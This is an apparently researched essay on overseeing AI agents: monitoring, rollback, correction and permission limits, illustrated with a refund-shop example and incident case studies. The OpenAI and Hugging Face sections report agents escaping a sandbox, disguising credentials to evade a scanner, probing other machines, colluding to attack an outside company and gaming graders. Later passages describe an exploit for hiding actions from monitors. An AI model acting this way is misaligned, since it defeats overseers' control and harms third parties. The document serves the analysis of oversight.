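Approval rates seem to rise with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who reviewed code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Devin, but hardly changed for Codex and Cursor. Among people who had reviewed several agents' code, however, the rate rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, not just one product. They may have become careless, but it is also possible that the agents all improved or that the reviewers learned which tasks to give them.

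Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so a long series of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline more than trust. The requests are also often unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to their files; some reports involved both. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. The study covered only reports of damage, so it doesn't show how often the same habits do no harm.

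People can review fewer individual actions and still oversee an agent well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching for signs of trouble instead of judging each action. The shop could do something similar by approving small refunds automatically and sending its clerk only the unusual ones. It could occasionally include a deliberate mistake to check whether she is still reading them.

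### Undoing what the agent did

Rollback, or returning a system to a checkpoint, works for files and databases that the overseer controls. When the system belongs to someone else, the overseer needs to offset the earlier action with a new one, called a compensating action. For example, a charge can reverse a refund.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last kind. The table applies this scheme to the refund agent's actions.

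| What the agent did | Can the shop undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the orders and the policy | Nothing changed | The agent has read the customer's data |
| Sent the $400 refund | Fully while the payment is on hold; afterwards perhaps, if the customer returns the money | Possible fees, and a loss if she refuses |
| Marked order 7713 "refunded" | Yes, by restoring the old entry | Anything another program did because of the entry |
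| E-mailed the customer | No, only follow with a correction | She has read that the refund is hers |
| Wrote the closing note | Yes, but the shop should add a correction and keep the original | The original note, as evidence |

Undoing all this does not complete the task, because the shop still owes the customer $40 for the kettle. The shop could also lose her goodwill by asking for money back after telling her in writing that it was hers. For a small overpayment, letting her keep the difference may be cheaper.

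*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that combines rollback with compensation. It saves the agent's sandbox and records the agent's place in its sequence of calls to outside services. To return to that point, it runs the compensating action for each later call, most recent first, and then restores the sandbox. The reverse order matters when one change depends on another. For instance, the shop has to cancel the courier before it returns the reserved kettle to stock.

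*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems for undoing an agent's actions. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions before the work begins, while STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate agent can undo them. *POLAR* criticises both because nobody can inspect the recovery path until after the action. A clerk deciding whether to allow a refund, for example, would benefit from seeing beforehand how the shop could reverse it. An agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint also loses its memory of the mistake and may repeat it. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent and its environment together but carries over notes from the failed attempt.

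Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new harm, because it may make the same payment twice. *ACRFence* cites an industry study that found three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's ADK, have no built-in protection against running an action twice. Google's documentation warns that rewinding an agent doesn't undo its effects on outside systems.

This is harder when several agents work at once. If the shop restores its whole order database to the moment before the wrong refund, it also erases every order that other agents and customers have made since. *ACRFence* lists reports that the undo function in Cursor, a coding tool, reverted the work of unrelated agents. Reversing only the refund agent's changes avoids the problem, provided no other agent has already acted on them.

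There is little evidence on how well such systems work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, classified 435 works and found that only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. Liu and colleagues' experiment tests rollback only in a narrow sense, because the monitor deletes the last step from the agent's history rather than reversing an action such as a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery designs and notes that Planarian's approach works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. All of the designs still require someone or something to check what has already reached outside services and reconcile any differences.

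A delay before an irreversible action is often more useful than any of these. The shop's software can accept the agent's refund and e-mail, then hold both for an hour before sending them. During that hour, they are easy to cancel. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a design in which a service rechecks each request when it takes effect, rejects outdated ones, and sends the rest through a queue that prevents duplicates.

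A delay also makes slow monitors more useful. In the earlier example, late alerts halved the share of bad runs in which the shop could prevent the loss, from 90% to 45%. If all the late alerts arrive within the hour and someone acts on them, that figure returns to 90%. Every customer with a valid claim then waits an hour longer for her money, though most would hardly notice. An agent that has to shut a leaking valve or block a stolen card can't wait that long, so its overseer has to rely on checks before the action.

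## Correcting the agent and returning it to service

A replay that ends with the right refund fixes only that run, on a copy of the shop's systems. The agent that serves the next customer will still get the same confusing order list, so the engineer needs a lasting correction. She can change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, the monitor that checks it, or the model it runs on.

### Choosing what to change

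| What to change | For the refund agent | What it does about the cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State that a refund covers only the damaged item | Removes a misreading of the policy | The agent may forget or ignore the new rule |
| Tool | Print product names in the order list | Removes mix-ups that come from missing or confusing information | Other tools may have the same fault |
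| Permissions | Send refunds above $100 to a clerk | Limits the damage from any cause, for this one kind of action | Legitimate refunds wait too |
| Monitor | Hold a refund if the product doesn't match the complaint | Limits the damage from any cause that leaves a visible sign | The agent keeps making the mistake |
| Model | Retrain or replace it | Can remove a conflicting aim or a tendency to obey planted text | High cost, and a risk of new faults |

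New instructions, better tools and a different model help only if the diagnosis is right, while a refund limit or a monitor can work without a diagnosis. An engineer who isn't sure of the cause can therefore use both kinds of measure. For example, she could add product names and send large refunds to a clerk until she knows whether the names helped.

To find that out, she has to count the wrong refunds the agent tries to make, including those the clerk stops. If she counted only completed refunds, the product names would seem to have worked even if they had done nothing.

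Instructions and tools are usually the easiest things to change first. The shop can edit an instruction or restore the old wording in a minute, whereas retraining can change the model's behaviour on every task. But instructions, like one-off warnings, can lose their effect over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions during such runs.

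### Testing the correction

The engineer starts with the cases that failed, running each repeatedly with the old version and the new one. If the old version picks the wrong order 10% of the time and the new one 2%, she needs about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

She then needs fresh variants, because she designed the correction with the kettle in mind. The customer might not name the product, might write in another language, or might have bought two kettles on different dates, in which case product names wouldn't help. A colleague who hasn't seen the correction should write these variants, for the same reason that whoever tunes a monitor shouldn't see all of its test cases.

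The next test uses ordinary complaints to check whether the correction has removed abilities or caused new failures. A customer whose $400 coffee machine arrived broken should still get her money back, but an agent with a new warning about refunds might refuse valid claims or start asking everyone for photographs. If 300 ordinary runs contain no new failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten customers a day in a shop that receives 1,000 complaints a day.

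No practical test can rule out failures that rare, so the shop should return the agent to service gradually. It could give the corrected agent one complaint in twenty, hold its refunds for an hour and keep the old version ready. If the correction changed the model, the shop must also recalibrate its monitors.

### Automated researchers that retrain models

Retraining takes researchers a lot of time, and several groups have tried to automate it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a larger test on ten failures. Its later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more cautious.

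| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when someone disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction planted in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
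| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate monitor read their code to enforce this.

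The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the training covers. For a benchmark b whose best possible score is 1, it is

closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is 20%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, even if it improves the others.

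To check for lost abilities, the researchers tested the retrained models on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the retrained model's 95% interval on any of the three was entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, because a model that dropped from 60% to 52% correct on a 500-question test would still pass.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated adversarial conversations. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, which is a good reason to test any correction on more than the case that prompted it.

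### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The team then carried out every idea and scored it in the same way.

The best automated method searched for an average of 6.4 hours and beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On three of them, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

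Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see results and revise their ideas, while the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would still be about 8 points too high.

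Anthropic's most striking numbers need care because they compare the agents' best methods with the average of the researchers' proposals. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Automation does cost less. Each agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the training chips. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that didn't, though all of the agents had read the same published research, most of it presumably written by people.

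The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was itself a Claude model that read the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic cautions that future models may not reveal their cheating so readily.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced these scores, so the trial is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

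The agents in these experiments tried many changes and kept whatever raised the score, without first diagnosing why a model flattered or deceived. This works when a benchmark can be used to test a correction within an hour. The refund shop has no benchmark to test whether its agent confuses two orders, and would have to build one before an automated researcher could help.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that, in research whose results are hard to check, agents under pressure to produce good-looking results will make the kinds of mistake that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built on the same model may also all make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid results that are hard to check. They note that they didn't test, among other things, whether the gains survive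 extensive further training on other tasks.

### OpenAI's long-running model, from pause to return

In an account dated 20 July 2026, OpenAI describes how it corrected an agent and returned it to service. The agent was an unreleased general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited group of its own staff access to the model and was monitoring its behavior.

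In one test, the model was told to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

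In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so the scanner would not recognise it. The model told the user what it was doing and why. A monitor that checked each action separately could have rated every step acceptable.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused access and made four changes before restoring it. It built new evaluations from the observed failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the work continue.

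To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It didn't publish percentages or the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate the monitor's recall.

OpenAI gives three examples of what the safeguards missed. The model started a second coding session with its protections switched off, although it didn't need to. It looked around the same user's other machines and tried, but failed, to enter other employees' machines. It issued a command to kill every program it had permission to kill on one machine. That command timed out before it ran, so the severity stayed low partly by luck.

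OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not attempt the same thing again in a replay, because of randomness and because the replay environments are imperfect copies of the originals. Some of the clean replays may therefore have been clean by chance.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was still adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

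The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to break its limits and do little to prevent them. He also doubts that the model had simply forgotten those limits. The credential case supports him, because the model explained how it was getting round a scanner and so had not forgotten the scanner. Training it to remember instructions may well have helped with other failures. But OpenAI reported how many attempts the safeguards caught, not how often the model still made them, so there is better evidence that the monitor works than that the model changed.

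### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills that OpenAI was running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
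|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from a restricted research environment, and around this time an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that they needn't stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings back a rebuilt service and resumes its hacking tests |
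| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
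| 21 July | OpenAI announces its responsibility |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and related versions |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages. OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Both companies had been investigating the same attack, and Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

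OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this admission. OpenAI doesn't rank the signals, but its report describes three obvious candidates: the internal team's observation in late May, the alert of 27 June and the takeover that responders found on 5 July.

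The alert of 27 June looks like the clearest missed chance. It came less than a day after agents had gained administrator access, and the staff on call correctly connected it to the test and to the agents' improvised message board. They had enough information to stop the test two weeks before the attack. But people who expect to see hacking during a hacking test could easily mistake a real problem for normal test activity.

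The repair of 5 and 6 July shows why fresh variants matter. Responders removed a password that many agents shared and blocked the routes the agents had used. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so the correction appeared to work. About 35 hours later, agents got through by another route. OpenAI had fixed a fault in the service, but the agents still had the same reasons to try to reach outside addresses.

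### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

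OpenAI traces the habit to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. The automated grader rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs, it found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on.

The evidence fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation, found in old records by people who knew what they were looking for. A stronger test would repeat part of the training without the faulty tasks and count the attempts at cheating. That would be expensive and would require deliberately recreating a dangerous model for comparison.

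An outside team reached a somewhat different view of the motive. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

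The difference affects which correction would work. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. If that is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed their reason to attack. OpenAI would instead need to remove the impossible tasks or stop rewarding this behaviour in training.

METR's conclusion is cautious. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators found these agents to have "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits for this work but did not pay the investigators.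 Their review covered activity from 26 June onwards, a month after agents had first reached the internet, so it could not establish how the behaviour arose.

METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to investigate the worst ones to find out what drove the agents and how training produced it. The Decoder reports that METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work, or at least to check it.

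### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI describes the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop, and its corrections address both. It has tightened network access for its research systems and now runs risky code in stronger sandboxes. It is also adding training against cheating and unauthorised access.

An OpenAI experiment suggests that changing a model's instructions and surrounding software can make it much less likely to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model does this during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Even after a hundredfold reduction, there might still be several attempts in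 a test with thousands of runs.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had concentrated on staff who used coding agents and largely left out research tests such as ExploitGym. The company aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

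Such a rule could have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 (UTC), and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of one of OpenAI's own servers. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before both.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but it is another test on a past case. OpenAI extended the monitor after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different. According to Axios, the company was still holding back some of its work when the report appeared, including the release of GPT-6 Astra.

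### Where the time went

The long-running model caused fairly little trouble between its first unwanted behaviour and the pause, because few people were using it and OpenAI was watching. OpenAI put most of its work into intervention, building a monitor and new evaluations before it restored access. Diagnosis may be the weakest part of that case, since the model returned to service without a convincing explanation of why it had tried to get around its limits.

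The automated researchers spent their two days trying out interventions. They spent almost no time on identification, because benchmarks showed immediately whether a failure was still there.

The Hugging Face incident lost time at all three tasks.

| Period | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 days | Identification: one team had seen signs of trouble, but the leaders responsible for responding had not grasped their significance |
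| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | Intervention: staff had traced the alert to the test but let it continue |
| 5 to 8 July | 3 days | Diagnosis: responders repaired the service without addressing why agents kept attacking it |
| 8 to 19 July | 11 days | Identification: no alert led OpenAI to the new activity |
| 19 July | 5½ hours | Intervention: agents kept working after the alert |

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) places the main fault in OpenAI's response. That fits the first six weeks, when people at OpenAI had evidence of a problem and did too little with it. It fits less well for the 11 days from 8 July, which included the attack on Hugging Face, because no monitor had flagged the activity and so nobody could respond to it.

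The 30-minute rule would help most in a case like the one on 27 June, because it makes pausing the default and requires staff to justify carrying on. But it still depends on their judgment. The staff on call that day knew that the activity came from a hacking test, and they might have taken that as proof of a false alarm.

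## Judging how much an agent may be allowed to do

OpenAI returned its long-running model to limited service without having a full explanation of its behaviour. Anyone who deploys an agent makes a similar decision with incomplete knowledge. How much they can safely allow the agent to do depends on which parts of their oversight they can rely on.

### Five tests of maturity

A method of oversight is mature if organisations use it at scale, agree on what counts as success and know how often it succeeds. It should also work outside the setting where researchers tested it, and buyers should be able to hold suppliers to a common standard. Meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, people stop agents every day, but companies rarely publish how often they do so in time.

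The table applies the five tests to six kinds of oversight. "Not known" marks missing evidence, which is different from evidence of failure.

| Task | Used at scale | Agreed measure | Measured performance | Results outside tests | Common standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Partly: recall and false alarms, but per step or per run | Yes: Claude Code's monitor caught 83% of 52 real cases | Partly: weaker on real cases than on planted ones | No |
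| Diagnosis from traces | By engineers, yes; by tools, not known | No: rival definitions of the responsible step | Yes: tools find about a third of the steps in long runs | Not known | No |
| Diagnosis from internals | No: a few developers, on their own models | No | No: case studies only | One cause confirmed in training data | No |
| Stopping | Yes | No | Not known | Incident reports only | No |
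| Undoing | For files and databases | For files and databases | Not known for agents | Not known, apart from reports of failures | No |
| Lasting correction | Yes | Partly: share of a benchmark gap closed | Yes: 26% to 96% on ten failures | Partly: gains carried over to unseen benchmarks | No |

No task passes the last test. OpenTelemetry's draft covers the format of the records but not how accurate a monitor has to be. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring AI after deployment are at an early stage.

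Even simple checks may be less common than expected. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, a position paper arguing for such checks, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether 12 public agent systems had a rule that the software accepts a task as finished only when there is hard evidence, such as a test result. Only two systems documented one, though others may have such a rule without describing it. The refund shop could easily introduce one by refusing to close a complaint until the payment processor lists a refund for the right product.

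### Is identification really ahead?

The table gives some support to the common assumption that identification is the most advanced of these tasks. In Canale and Soulis's simulated retailer, live supervisors recognised nearly every failing run but rescued fewer than half. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested their monitors on real or realistic cases, but hardly anyone has done the same for methods of stopping agents or undoing their actions.

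However, the success rates aren't directly comparable, because a monitor chooses between two answers while a tool that names the responsible step chooses among dozens. Finding a third of the responsible steps in long runs is much better than guessing, even though it looks poor next to a monitor that catches 83% of bad actions.

Some kinds of problem are also much easier to identify than others. Dubey's statistical monitor caught many agents that were stuck in loops but few that were working normally from a wrong document. The coffee machine refund would have looked just as normal.

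TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, lists several real cases that stayed hidden for months. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. These are the bad cases, and the public seldom hears about problems that a monitor caught within a minute. But they happened at companies with far better monitoring than a shop could afford.

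A monitor also can't flag actions that never reach it. In a pilot exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

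Identification has therefore been measured better than diagnosis or intervention. It is probably also the most reliable of the three when behaviour looks obviously wrong, but it may well be the least reliable when mistakes look like normal work.

### How one weak link limits the rest

To stop a harmful run in time, an overseer has to succeed at several steps in a row. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful runs, 80% of those alerts come early enough, and the stop then works 95% of the time. For preventing a recurrence, suppose the shop detects 90% of failures, correctly diagnoses half of those, and durably fixes 80% of those it diagnoses.

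stopped in time = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.68

recurrence prevented = 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.36

The shop fails to stop about a third of harmful runs and leaves nearly two thirds of the causes unfixed, even though none of the individual figures looks disastrous. The next table shows what the shop would gain by improving one figure at a time.

| What improves | Assumed rate | Overall result if the rate rises by 5 points | Overall result if the rate reaches 100% |
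|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping: detection | 90% | 72% | 76% |
| Stopping: early alerts | 80% | 73% | 86% |
| Stopping: the stop itself | 95% | 72% | 72% |
| Recurrence: detection | 90% | 38% | 40% |
| Recurrence: diagnosis | 50% | 40% | 72% |
| Recurrence: the fix | 80% | 38% | 45% |

Raising the lowest rate helps most, by a wide margin when that rate is diagnosis. A perfect monitor would raise the share of recurrences prevented only from 36% to 40%. The shop should also consider how much time and work each improvement would take. Better diagnosis may need years of research, while the shop could have nearly every alert arriving early enough by next week if it held payments for an hour.

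Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one was measured on the cases that got through the previous step, but people often take them from separate tests. Suppose half of the failures are obvious, and the monitor detects all of them and engineers correctly diagnose 80% of those they are given. The other half are subtle, and the monitor detects 80% of them and engineers correctly diagnose 20% of those they are given. The averages are still 90% and 50%, and their product is 45%. But the shop would detect and correctly diagnose 48% of all failures, because the ones it detects are more likely to be ones it can diagnose.

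Improving one link can also weaken another. If the shop sets its monitor to raise alerts sooner, on less evidence, detection might fall to 80% while the share of early alerts rises to 95%. The result would be 72% instead of 68%, so the change would be worthwhile unless the extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

Correlated failures matter most for backups. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful payments and their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If both rely on the same order list and the list is wrong, the same 10% may get past both. A refund limit is a good backup for a monitor because it doesn't depend on understanding the complaint.

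The calculation also has to include the monitor's coverage, which is easy to forget. If the monitor sees only 75% to 94% of the traffic, the 68% falls to between 51% and 64%. That assumes harmful runs are no more common in the unmonitored traffic, which would be wrong if an agent had learned to avoid detection by acting there.

How reliable an agent must be depends on its work. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises a Princeton filing which argues that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that goes wrong in 0.5% of runs is 99.5% reliable. If overseers stop 68% of the bad runs in time, reliability rises to 99.84%, which is acceptable for a shop's small refunds but not for a power grid. Overseers would have to stop 80% of the bad runs to reach 99.9%, and 99.8% of them to reach 99.999%.

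### Setting the refund agent's permissions

The shop can begin by listing its agent's capabilities. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, recommends rating an agent by these rather than by its individual tools, because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. Two of the paper's categories fit the refund agent, which carries out business transactions and sends official communications without a person reading them first. The framework then attaches controls at three levels, from fundamental ones that every organisation must adopt to extra ones for high-risk systems.

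For each action, the shop estimates the loss and asks whether it could reverse the effect.

| Action | Worst likely loss | Can the shop reverse it? | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up orders and policy | One customer's data reaches another | Not once someone has read it | Allow, but only for the customer who wrote in |
| Refund an order | The full amount | Yes, during a one-hour hold | A clerk approves every refund at first |
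| Mark an order "refunded" | A wrong record | Yes, from the saved entry | Allow |
| E-mail the customer | A promise the shop has to honour | Only during the hold | Hold it with the refund |
| Change its own limits or the policy | No clear upper bound | Perhaps not | Never allow |

The spending limit can follow from the evidence. A $2 check on a refund is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake multiplied by the unrecoverable amount exceeds $2. The shop doesn't know the chance of a mistake. But if clerks have checked n refunds and found none wrong, the error rate is unlikely to be above 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. If the shop cautiously assumes that rate and that it would never recover the money, the agent may refund without a check up to

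limit = $2 ÷ (3/n) = $2 × n/3

After 60 correct refunds, the limit is $40, enough for the kettle. After 300 it is $200, and after 600 it is $400. An agent that refunds the wrong order five times in 1,000 on average would probably make about three mistakes in 600 refunds. Its highest plausible error rate would be about 1.3%, and its limit about $155.

The refunds that clerks have checked need to resemble the ones the agent will handle alone. If nearly all of the 600 were for cheap items bought by customers with a single order, they are weak evidence about how the agent would handle a customer with two orders and a $400 coffee machine. The shop should therefore keep a separate count for each price range, and perhaps another for customers with several recent orders.

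The formula also assumes that mistakes happen at random, which isn't true of attacks. Someone who finds a sentence that tricks the agent into paying $40 can use it a thousand times in an afternoon. Limits on the total paid per customer and per day should stay in place however good the agent's history is.

Before the agent handles any money alone, the shop needs to test that it can stop the agent and undo its actions. It can order a stop at every point in a run on a copy of its systems, including between the refund and the e-mail, and time how long the agent takes to halt. Supporting the assumed 95% success rate would take 59 successful tests in a row, because a stop that failed one time in 20 would pass that many less than 5% of the time. To test undoing, a clerk can cancel a held refund and check that the order entry, the e-mail queue and the payment processor's list all agree afterwards.

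The shop also has to decide in advance what to do when it notices a problem but can't explain it. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. For the refund agent, the plan could be to send all refunds to clerks while the agent continues to look up orders and draft replies. The shop could do this before finding the cause and still keep much of the agent's usefulness.

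Permissions should then widen in small steps. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep reassessing them. The shop should also be able to narrow permissions again. A new model version, a redesigned order list or a rewritten policy makes the old refunds weaker evidence, so the shop should start a new count. Checking another 600 refunds would cost $1,200, which the shop should consider before deciding to install an update.

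### What caution costs

If clerks checked all 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would pay $2,000 to prevent five mistakes. If a wrong refund costs the shop $60 on average, the checks would save $300 a day, less than a sixth of what they cost. At four minutes each, they would also take 67 hours a day, the full working day of eight or nine clerks, so the agent would save little work.

With a limit of $400, the clerks might see only 50 refunds a day. Checking those costs $100 a day and prevents one wrong refund every four days, so the checks save about as much as they cost. Sending the clerks fewer cases may also improve their judgment, because people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them carefully.

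The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Most customers wouldn't notice an hour's wait for a refund, but a programmer would notice an agent that stops for permission every few minutes. If programmers had spent a minute on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, they would have been interrupted for 12 hours in total to find the seven that the automatic reviewer refused.

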